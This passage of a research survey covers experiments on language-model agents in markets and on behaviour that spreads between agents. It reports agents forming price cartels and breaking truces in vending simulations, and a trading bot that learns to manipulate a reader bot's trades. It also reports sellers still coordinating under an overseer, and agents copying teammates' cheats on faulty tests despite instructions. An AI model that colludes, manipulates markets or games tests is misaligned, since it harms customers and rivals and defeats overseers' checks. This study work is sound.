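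Following a price trend is harder to classify. When Gemini 3 Flash gave up its forecast of 60, it was responding to the other agents' behaviour through the price. That resembles herding, but its task was to predict the price, which the other agents' forecasts helped to determine. Low herding in Hansen and Lee's sense therefore doesn't rule out a bubble.

Using the same model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, either. The investors in Anand and colleagues' fund game made different choices even though they shared a model and a prompt. This may be because the best choice in the middle range of that game depends on a guess about what the others will do, whereas in the herding experiment a simple calculation gives every copy the same answer. If so, agents that share a model are most likely to trade the same way when the news seems to have an obvious meaning.

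## Collusion experiments with language-model agents

Most collusion experiments with language-model agents make them sellers of goods rather than traders, because researchers can then calculate both the competitive price and the monopoly price. In the simplest experiments, the agents can't exchange messages, so they affect one another only through prices.

### Two sellers who cannot talk

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set the prices of rival products for 300 rounds. They used the market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning programs. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and a lower price attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them. The demand formula gives these profits per round:

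| Prices | Profits |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 each |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 41.2 and 20.0 |

Each agent received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, give the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a program.

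Fish and colleagues first ran their experiment with GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitors. Its prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets of instructions they tried. In February 2026 they repeated one version of the experiment with GPT-5.2. Over the last 50 rounds, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, about 70% and 55% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

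The average profit was 27.2, only 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. They must often have charged different prices, or prices so high that they reduced their own profits, so they were not coordinating smoothly.

### Small changes in wording

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents two sets of instructions that differed only in their last few lines, and ran each version 21 times. In the first, the agents were to explore many strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. The first version led to profits close to a monopolist's, while the second led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.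 Agents given the first version also answered, in all 20 tests, that a lower price sells more, so the reminder added no new information.

When a seller with the first prompt competed against one with the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the more aggressive prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm that compared the two sellers' profits might therefore switch to the aggressive prompt, just as an engineer might switch to the slower-forgetting program in Dou and colleagues' simulations.

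Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by adding to the aggressive prompt that profit now is better than profit later. In theory, impatience weakens collusion, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, and the agents' notes became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Someone checking these prompts for legal risk would have had trouble predicting which led to the highest prices.

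Prompt wording also affected profits in an auction experiment. Two bidders repeatedly competed for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value and left them with no profit. Agents earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when their prompt pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often. The auction is closer to trading than the pricing task is, since informed buyers in a financial market also gain by keeping the price down.

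### Do the agents punish price cuts?

High prices could come from a threat of punishment or from a failure to try lower prices. Fish and colleagues looked for evidence of punishment in the agents' notes and in their reactions to each other.

Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound completed runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount, so erasing the notes can't explain both results. Plans to avoid price wars therefore did raise prices, but by less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

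The reactions were weaker still. Under the prompt that produced the highest prices, when a rival's price fell by 0.10, the agent's next price fell by about 0.01 on average. Even if the rival's cut were permanent, the agent's price would eventually fall by only about 0.02. This average reaction is too weak to make undercutting unprofitable, since a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn about 39 a round, up from 33.7.

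These averages come mostly from ordinary variation in prices, and the agents might react more strongly to a sudden deep cut. Forcing one agent to undercut, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs, would show whether they do. The results so far fit the broad definition of collusion that Dou and colleagues use, but don't show the enforcement that Tran and Yu require.

Some of the prices look like mistakes. Under the prompt that warned against undermining profitability, GPT-4 agents sometimes charged more than the monopoly price, which benefits neither seller. The warning may simply have discouraged them from trying lower prices.

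### Dividing a market, and tuning prompts for profit

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In a 2024 experiment by Lin, Ojha and colleagues, firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to sell. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that the firms had a memory of earlier rounds but could not message one another, and that they came to specialise in different goods.

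A simple example shows why dividing a market is profitable. Suppose two firms can each sell two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 12 minus the total quantity sold. If the firms compete in both goods, each sells 4 units of each good at a price of 4 and earns 32 in total. If they take one good each, each sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36. A firm that then sells 3 units of its rival's good earns another 9 at once, but it lowers the rival's profit by 18 and gives the rival a reason to enter its own market. Trading agents could divide a market in the same way by specialising in different stocks. Specialisation alone is weak evidence of collusion, though, since a firm may drop a good simply because it is bad at making it.

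Firms that tune their agents for profit might also end up with collusive instructions that nobody intended. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an experiment in which automatically optimised prompts led to stable tacit collusion near the monopoly price. The strategy also worked in new markets.

Whether tuning by real firms would have the same effect probably depends on what they tune against. If a firm tests its prompts against a rival whose behaviour never changes, undercutting may look best because the rival never retaliates. If the rival responds, or both firms' prompts change together, not undercutting can earn more.

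### What messages add

To measure the effect of messages, researchers need to run the same market with and without them. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, using language-model agents as five buyers and five sellers of an unnamed metal. Each buyer values a unit at $100, and each seller's cost is $80. Each agent can trade one unit per round for 30 rounds. The market pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the midpoint between its bid and its ask.

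In half the sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest using the messages to collude, although Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the hint. They ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1:

| | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, out of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
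| Without messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 |

The numbers of trades are rough estimates, obtained by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade.

Messages raised the average trade price by $2.81, or about 3%. This estimate is uncertain because there were so few sessions, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two average prices overlap ($88.06 to $92.87 with messages and $86.18 to $89.69 without). The sellers' asks differed more clearly. With messages, the asks stayed above $90 on average and moved closer together over time. Without messages, sellers asked for more than $90 only in about the first ten rounds.

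An attempt at collusion can harm customers even when it fails to enrich the colluders. Despite their higher prices, the sellers earned less in total with messages, apparently because they held out for prices that buyers refused to pay and so made fewer trades. The buyers' combined gains fell by more than half, from about $980 to about $410, though the profit estimates are also uncertain.

Any price between $80 and $100 is competitive in this market, because all five buyers would want to buy and all five sellers would want to sell at that price. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but it is only the price that splits the gains evenly. An average of $90.52 is therefore not evidence of collusion by itself, and the difference between the two conditions is better evidence.

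The researchers also had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each seller's private reasoning and score it for coordination from 1 to 4. Scores were significantly higher in the sessions with messages. The model gave nearly the same scores on a second reading, but that shows only that it was consistent. Ren and colleagues conclude from later experiments that an agent's written reasoning is not a reliable sign of whether it is colluding.

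The choice of model mattered as well. In another set of sessions, all with messages, Agrawal and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 sellers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, who were more willing to lower their asks to get a trade:

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 |
| Five Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |

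The mixed group charged less than the GPT-4.1 group but earned slightly more, probably because it made more trades. The confidence intervals overlap here too, so the groups' profit ranking is uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues found that mixing models didn't always make sellers less inclined to coordinate.

### Oversight and pressure from a boss

In further sessions, Agrawal and colleagues warned the sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone who colluded. An overseer agent read the messages, and once it found strong signs of collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. In other sessions, each seller received a note in which the company's chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission the seller if it didn't maintain healthy profit margins.

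| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, out of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Oversight | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| Pressure | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Both | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

Both effects on price are larger than the effect of messages, and the confidence intervals don't overlap with those of the ordinary sessions. Oversight lowered the price below its level in the sessions without messages. But it combined a warning with a limit on what sellers could write, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after the limit took effect.

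When the chief executive put pressure on the sellers, oversight made almost no difference to the price. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the sellers prioritized satisfying their boss over avoiding punishment. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the note rewarded a high average price per trade, not a high total profit, so even a seller that ignored its rivals would have had good reason to refuse low-priced trades. The researchers accept that the sellers may have kept prices high without colluding.

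### Shop agents that agreed on prices

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and can email one another. The emails provide a written record of agreements, so there is much less doubt about whether the agents colluded.

Language-model agents have often colluded on prices in business simulations. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and recruited all three of its competitors, according to the website Claude World. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had, and that it also ran its business less successfully. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed price-fixing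 cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Newer models are therefore not reliably more or less prone to collusion than older ones.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and emailed one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a summary by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. The one-cent difference made Sol the cheapest seller on the street. The agreement therefore did little to protect the others from competition, and it let Sol know their prices in advance.

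According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 went back on a truce 11 times over the whole test, while Sol did so twice and Kimi K3 once. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar coordination, including proposals to set price floors and to split products between the sellers. The firms in Lin and colleagues' study also split products between them, without exchanging any messages.

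These results are good evidence that current models will propose and accept illegal agreements in a simulation, but much weaker evidence about how those agreements affect prices. Andon Labs didn't compare the same market with and without email, and the competitive price of a simulated drink is hard to determine. A cartel also counts as one whether it lasts a day or a year.

### Objections to the experiments

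The problem persists in newer models. GPT-5.2 priced above the competitive level in Fish and colleagues' market, as GPT-4 had two years earlier, and several models from 2026 formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. In separate work, Fish and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models also tended to price above the competitive level, to varying degrees. It is less certain that messages affect newer models in the way Agrawal and colleagues measured, because they tested only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

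The runs can be criticized as too short. Agrawal and colleagues' sessions lasted 30 rounds, although in trials of more than 50 rounds little changed after bids and asks had met. Short runs could also understate collusion. The sellers in the double auction knew which round was the last, and nobody can punish a seller that cheats in that round. If all the sellers expect cheating in the last round, they have less reason to avoid cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The instructions to Fish and colleagues' agents did not specify a last round. Arena runs are much longer, at about 2,000 turns according to *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), though a turn can be any action, not just a price change.

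The small number of sellers is a more serious limit. Fish and colleagues used two sellers, the fewest that can collude, and theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number grows. Without messages, the five sellers in the double auction did not keep their asks above $90, which fits that prediction. But they also faced buyers who bargained, so the number of sellers may not be the reason. No new seller could enter the market and undercut the others in either experiment.

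The sellers also had better information than traders usually have. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and still found high prices. But according to their demand formula, these changes moved sales by only about 1% at the competitive price and 5% at the monopoly price. More importantly, each seller still saw its rival's exact price, whereas speculators on an exchange can't see one another's orders.

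Experiments can reasonably tell agents to seek profit, because a firm would give its own agents the same goal. Threatening agents with decommissioning is harder to defend as normal business practice. Fish and colleagues' comparison of prompts is more informative, because prices differed even though the prompts shared a goal of long-run profit.

Finally, the agents may have recognised a textbook game. Economists have written a great deal about two firms that repeatedly set prices, and a model trained on that work may have learned that both firms earn more by keeping prices high. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that public documents about antitrust influence language models' prices. They argue that this makes their results more worrying, because the models that firms use will have learned from the same documents. Their argument holds if a model also recognises the game in a real business,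 where costs change and competitors come and go. Researchers could test this by hiding the same pricing problem inside a more realistic task and checking whether prices stay as high.

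## Experiments in which agents' messages spread behaviour and move prices

The sellers in the collusion experiments wrote to rivals who also wanted high prices. A public post can reach traders who don't share the writer's interests and change what they buy. Most experiments test whether posts affect prices, but not whether price moves lead to more posts.

### A trading bot that controls a language model

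In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) put two bots in a simulated market, one that can write posts and another that reads them.

The writer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. It sees its own holdings and open orders, and recent snapshots of the order book. About every 30 seconds it chooses one number that sets how many shares to buy or sell, and a second that sets the tone of a post about the stock, which a language model then writes. Nobody tells it what the second number does or that another bot reads the posts.

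The reader follows a fixed rule. About once a minute it takes a random sample of recent posts, labels each one positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction the posts lean. Byrd generated the rest of its feed in advance by having a language model comment on real historical orders.

The market replays complete Nasdaq order records for eight stocks and one fund over five days. Both bots' orders enter the same order book as the historical ones and can move the price. For the baseline, Byrd let the two bots trade in the same market without the writer posting anything. These are the average daily results across the nine securities, from 180 trials of each version:

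| | Writer's profit | Reader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Writer can't post | $533 | −$17 |
| Writer can post | $803 | −$20 |

The writer's average profit was 50% higher with posts, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the bot learned to set the tone of its posts so that the reader's trades moved the price in the writer's favour. If so, a program that was only maximising profit learned a form of market manipulation by itself.

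The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Results varied so much between trials that, if the trials were independent, the typical error on the $270 difference would be about $200. Both versions used the same five days, which may make the comparison more reliable than that error implies, but five days is a small sample. Byrd also infers the manipulation from the profits, and doesn't report whether the tone of the posts matched the writer's buying and selling.

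The reader's losses grew by less than $3, so almost all of the writer's extra $270 must have come from the replayed historical orders. In a real market, the people and programs behind those orders could have cancelled or changed them when the price moved.

Byrd tested the writer on the same hour of trading it had trained on. When the bot traded alone, it made an average profit of more than $500 in that hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour of the same day, so it had mostly learned how prices moved in that one hour. Byrd didn't test whether posting would help in a period the bot hadn't trained on.

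### How easily posts mislead readers

The bot that reads the feed in Byrd's experiment cannot learn to distrust it. Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can learn, to see how much manipulation it takes before the new bot ignores the posts. It might take a lot, because the original bot's results typically varied by over $100 between trials, and with that much variation a bot would need a great many days to notice an extra loss of $3.

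Language-model agents can question what they read, but they don't always do so. Ren and colleagues' AutoRedTrader test generated fake financial news and refined it according to how a trading agent reacted. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only 27% changed the trade.

Posts seem to influence agents' trading more when they agree with one another. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, agents received eight comments every round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, every order the agents placed pushed the price towards the true value. When all eight said that the agents' reading of the true value was too high, that share fell to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the misleading comments also told agents to trade on a lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily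 agents follow instructions. Ross and colleagues didn't test a feed in which some comments rebutted the others.

### TwinMarket: investors who read, trade and post

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which posts and prices can affect each other. The investors are GPT-4o agents that trade ten industry indexes built from 50 large Shanghai stocks. Their profiles draw on 639 real users of the Chinese investment forum Xueqiu and include habits such as selling winning shares too early. Most of the results come from 100 agents trading over a simulated five months, from June to November 2023.

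On a trading day, each agent does the following:

1. It reads the forum posts that the system recommends, and can upvote, downvote or repost them.
2. It reads news and looks up information about stocks.
3. It updates a written statement of its beliefs about the economy, share valuations, recent price trends, other investors' mood and its own skill.
4. It decides whether to trade. An auction then combines all the agents' orders and sets the new prices.
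5. It posts its views on the forum, where other agents can read them later.

Beliefs pass between agents through these posts. The system recommends posts from agents with similar recent trades, and measures similarity by how much their trading overlaps. For example, if one agent's recent trading has a weight of 3 in technology and 1 in banks, and another's has a weight of 1 in each, the overlap is 2 out of a possible 4, or 0.5. The system then ranks posts that have more upvotes than downvotes by this score:

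score = log₁₀(net upvotes + 1) ÷ (age in days + 1)^1.8

A post from about two hours ago with 9 net upvotes scores 0.84 and ranks above a day-old post with 99, which scores 0.57. Agents therefore mostly see recent, popular opinions from investors who already trade as they do.

Yang and colleagues report a self-fulfilling prophecy in which optimistic agents bought, prices rose, and the higher prices made agents more optimistic. Eventually prices were too far above what the fundamentals supported, and both prices and optimism collapsed. The researchers measured optimism by having GPT-4o score each agent's statement of beliefs.

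The posts may not have caused this bubble. The belief score partly measures what agents think of recent price trends, so it would follow the price even if nobody posted. Language-model agents also formed bubbles in the laboratory markets described earlier, where they couldn't exchange messages. The forum was open in all the runs Yang and colleagues describe, so the bubble can't be compared with a run without the forum.

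In one version, Yang and colleagues gave the best-connected agents invented reports of economic collapse and failing companies instead of real news. Agents' belief scores were 27.5% lower than in the normal version, and prices fell sharply. The ratio of selling to buying rose from about 0.5 to about 1. The researchers call this panic selling, although a ratio of 1 means only that selling equalled buying. An agent that believed the reports would have had good reason to sell without discussing them with anyone, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the forum either.

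### Do realistic prices show that the posts matter?

TwinMarket's prices shared four statistical features with real ones:

- Very large moves were more common than a bell curve would predict.
- Turbulent days tended to follow turbulent days.
- Trading volume and returns rose together.
- Falls showed a weak tendency to continue.

These similarities are weak evidence about communication because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, simpler models in which traders follow fixed rules can also produce the first two features.

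They also ran the simulation with 1,000 agents, and the resulting index had a correlation of 0.77 with the real one. But the agents read real news from those months, and GPT-4o may have learned about the period in training. Ren and colleagues describe tests in which language models recalled exact index levels from before the end of their training data, even when told not to. A simulation of a period after the model's training would be a better test.

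### Shared conventions without a plan

Experiments outside markets show more clearly how behaviour spreads between agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of only its own last five rounds and isn't told that it belongs to a group.

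Every group eventually settled on one letter. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters did not win equally often, even when individual agents started with no measurable preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M first 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. But they reacted differently to the two letters after failing to match. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%. This asymmetry built up over repeated games until most groups settled on M. Testing a single agent before it interacted with others would not have revealed the bias.

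Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% of the group (one agent in a group of 48) and 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Traders who collude without an agreement must similarly settle on how much to hold back. The naming game suggests that language-model agents could settle on a common number through repeated contact. But a colluding trader can earn more by breaking the convention, an incentive that players in the naming game don't have.

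### Cheating that spreads through shared work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of a forbidden behaviour in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and not to write code that tricked the test. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled to show whether each had been accepted.

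These results come from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the acceptance label as permission to cheat, and they often mentioned it in their reasoning. The record also shows them a method that works, which would explain why some copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. Both explanations can be true, since changing only the label affected how many agents cheated but didn't stop the copying.

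Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its six neighbours' code without any labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Where planted honest agents stayed silent, 30% of the other agents were cheating after three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents with and without cheating neighbours may have differed in other ways, so the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that seeing cheating causes agents to copy it. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed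 the rule.

Warnings reduced cheating, but less so once a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if the record marked it as accepted. In the networks, warnings kept the share of cheats at 12%, compared with 30% without them.

### What carries over to markets

Hansen and Lee's trading agents almost never copied other traders, while most of Vaid's agents copied their teammates. One likely reason is that a trade reveals what somebody did but not why, or whether it worked. Vaid's record contained a complete method and often an assessment of whether it worked. If this explanation is right, agents that share strategies and results will imitate one another more than agents that see only prices and trades. Researchers could test this by giving trading agents otherwise identical information, with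 and without a successful teammate's strategy.

The aim of the naming game is to match others, and honest agents in Vaid's experiments could never pass the test. But a trader in a market can profit by disagreeing with a mistaken crowd. Rising prices also discourage copying, whereas a programming cheat works equally well however many agents use it. These differences should limit imitation in markets, except when traders are buying to resell.

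Real feeds also contain rivals and sceptics, some of whom profit by exposing false claims, but the experiments mostly leave them out. Byrd's market has one strategic writer, and the misleading comments in Ross and colleagues' market all agree. Vaid's results suggest that an early warning could help a lot, but that a late one might not. A trader who sees that early buyers have already made money may treat their profits much as Vaid's agents treated the acceptance label. This comparison is speculative because Vaid's agents weren't trading.

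Trading rules could change the results too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave language-model agents the same goods to trade under five sets of rules. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when one auction combined everyone's orders, but 71.5% in a continuous double auction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 100% and 35%. TwinMarket uses the first kind of auction, while most stock trading during the day uses the second. TwinMarket agents' reactions to posts might therefore move prices differently on a real exchange. This matters because FreedomIntelligence's web page, *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation*, presents the simulator as a place to test regulation.

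None of these experiments measures the gain of the loop between posts and prices. In Byrd's market, the writer can respond to current prices, but the rest of the feed can't. In TwinMarket, everyone can respond, but there is no version without the forum. Researchers could run the same market with a live forum, with no forum, and with posts copied from a different run, which would influence readers without responding to current prices. If prices swung more with the live forum than with the copied posts, the difference would be due to the loop.

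## Trading algorithms in real markets: statistical studies and crash investigations

Researchers cannot rerun a real market with one bot removed, so they have to rely on records that label some trades as automated, sudden changes in how a business sets its prices, or detailed reconstructions of a crash.

### Do programs in the currency market act alike?

Traders who follow the same strategy seldom trade with one another, because they all want to buy at the same time or sell at the same time. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) used this idea to test whether trading programs act alike. Its data ran from late 2003 to the end of 2007 and came from EBS, an electronic order book where banks and funds trade currencies. EBS recorded whether a person or a program sent each order. Programs were new to this market in 2003, but by the end of 2007 they took part in about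 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

In each trade, one side has posted a price and the other accepts it. Suppose programs post 40% of the prices and do 40% of the accepting. This invented table shows how 100 trades would divide if traders met at random, and how they might divide if the programs tended to want the same thing:

| | Person accepts person's price | Person accepts program's price | Program accepts person's price | Program accepts program's price |
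|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Similar programs | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

Chaboud and colleagues calculated one ratio for programs and one for people by dividing the number of times each group accepted a person's price by the number of times it accepted a program's price. R is the programs' ratio divided by the people's ratio. For example, if matching is random and both ratios are 1.5, R is 1. If the programs are similar to one another, and their ratio is 3 while the people's is 1, R is 3.

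In the real data, R was above 1 on more than 95% of days for all three currency pairs, so programs traded with each other less than chance would predict. Chaboud and colleagues point out in a 2013 draft that the same must then be true of people, so similar behaviour among people could also produce this result. They think similar programs are the likelier cause. Traders told them that only a few automated strategies were in use in those years, and R was highest for euro-yen, where many programs probably pursued the same strategy.

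That strategy was triangular arbitrage, which exploits inconsistencies between exchange rates. Suppose a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 110 yen. A euro should then cost 154 yen. If someone is paying 154.10 yen, a program can buy a euro for $1.40, sell it for 154.10 yen and change the yen into $1.4009, a profit of about 0.065%. Opportunities worth at least 0.01% existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% in 2007.

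Chaboud and colleagues estimate that automated trading caused part of this decline, and that opportunities disappeared faster when the programs acted more alike. The size of the second effect is hard to believe, because the estimate implies that a typical rise in similarity removed 1.5 seconds of opportunity per minute, when most minutes had only one or two seconds to begin with.

The researchers also looked for excess volatility, price moves that don't reflect changes in value. If a price is accurate, its move in one five-second interval shouldn't help anyone predict the next. More automated trading made these moves less predictable, mainly when programs were posting prices. Similarity between programs had no clear effect. In a 2009 version of the study, Chaboud and colleagues looked at volatility directly and found that, if anything, it was lower when programs did more of the trading.

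So programs that act alike can make prices more accurate, at least when they are all correcting the same obvious error. The published paper draws a conclusion only about the average effect, and a crash lasting a few minutes would barely change an average over four years. The data also end before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis.

### Fast traders in extreme price moves

Most high-frequency market makers have no duty to stay in the market when prices move violently. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they stay anyway. According to an earlier draft of the paper, the researchers used records from 2008 and 2009 in which Nasdaq had labelled 26 firms as high-frequency traders. They divided trading in 40 large stocks into ten-second intervals and selected the most extreme 0.1% of price moves, which gave them 45,200 moves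 averaging about 0.5%.

What the fast traders did depended on how many stocks were moving:

| Stocks with an extreme move in the same ten seconds | Fast traders' net trading, per stock |
|---|---|
| One | 1,296 shares against the move |
| Two or more | 549 shares in the direction of the move |

Fast traders as a group bought from sellers when a single stock fell sharply, but joined the selling when three or more fell together. The draft attributes this to risk limits, which a firm soon reaches if it buys ten falling stocks at once. If so, fast traders would be least reliable when other traders are acting alike across the whole market. In the sample, 57% of extreme moves happened in more than one stock at a time, although two thirds of the sample comes from three months of the 2008 crisis. The researchers found little evidence that fast traders caused the extreme moves.

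Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), however, found that fast traders made shorter crashes significantly worse, while slower traders supported the price. They studied extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010. Both results could be right, because a program might sell for one second and buy for the next nine, and a ten-second total shows only its net trading. But in their draft, Brogaard and colleagues also checked trading second by second and found no sign of fast traders switching sides in an average extreme move.

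Nasdaq's labels mark which trades came from fast traders as a group, but not which firm made each trade. The data can't show whether these firms were reacting to one another or each reached its own limit separately.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

The best field evidence that algorithms can weaken competition comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how stations' margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) changed after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public database, so the researchers had detailed prices for the whole country from 2016 to 2018.

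The database doesn't record who uses software, so they had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four signs they looked for:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each sign, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the arrival of the software.

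Adopters might also have earned more for some other reason, such as a better manager. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of head-office support for the software, which shouldn't depend on any one station's manager. This measure could still give misleading results if a brand introduced the software as part of a wider plan to raise prices.

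The figures changed as the researchers refined their method, as a comparison with the January 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues shows:

| | 2021 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs used to detect adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average rise in margin after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every local station adopted | about 38% | almost 40% |

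In both versions, stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting, which suggests that the software didn't simply predict demand better. In the 2021 draft, margins in areas with two stations didn't rise if only one adopted. The later version extends this to areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

The 2021 draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, possibly because the programs needed time to learn. By then, each station had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rival to match any cut has little to gain from cutting.

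This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a faster response to competitors was one of the signs used to identify adopters. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative because it wasn't part of the detection method. The researchers also don't know which software any station used. This matters because two stations with the same supplier might in effect have been sharing information, so tacit collusion would be clearer between stations with different suppliers. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

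This kind of collusion would be harder for traders on an exchange, because they can't see their rivals' orders the way petrol station owners can see a rival's exact price.

### August 2007: funds with the same positions

Between Monday 6 August and Thursday 9 August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares using statistical models, suffered record losses. One Renaissance Technologies fund was down 8.7% for the month, a Highbridge fund was down 18%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. On Friday 10 August, their strategies recovered much of what they had lost.

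The funds were "market-neutral". They bought shares their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of shares the models rated poorly. To sell short, a fund borrows shares and sells them, and must buy them back later. A fall in the whole market should hardly affect a market-neutral fund, but it is exposed to other funds that hold the same positions.

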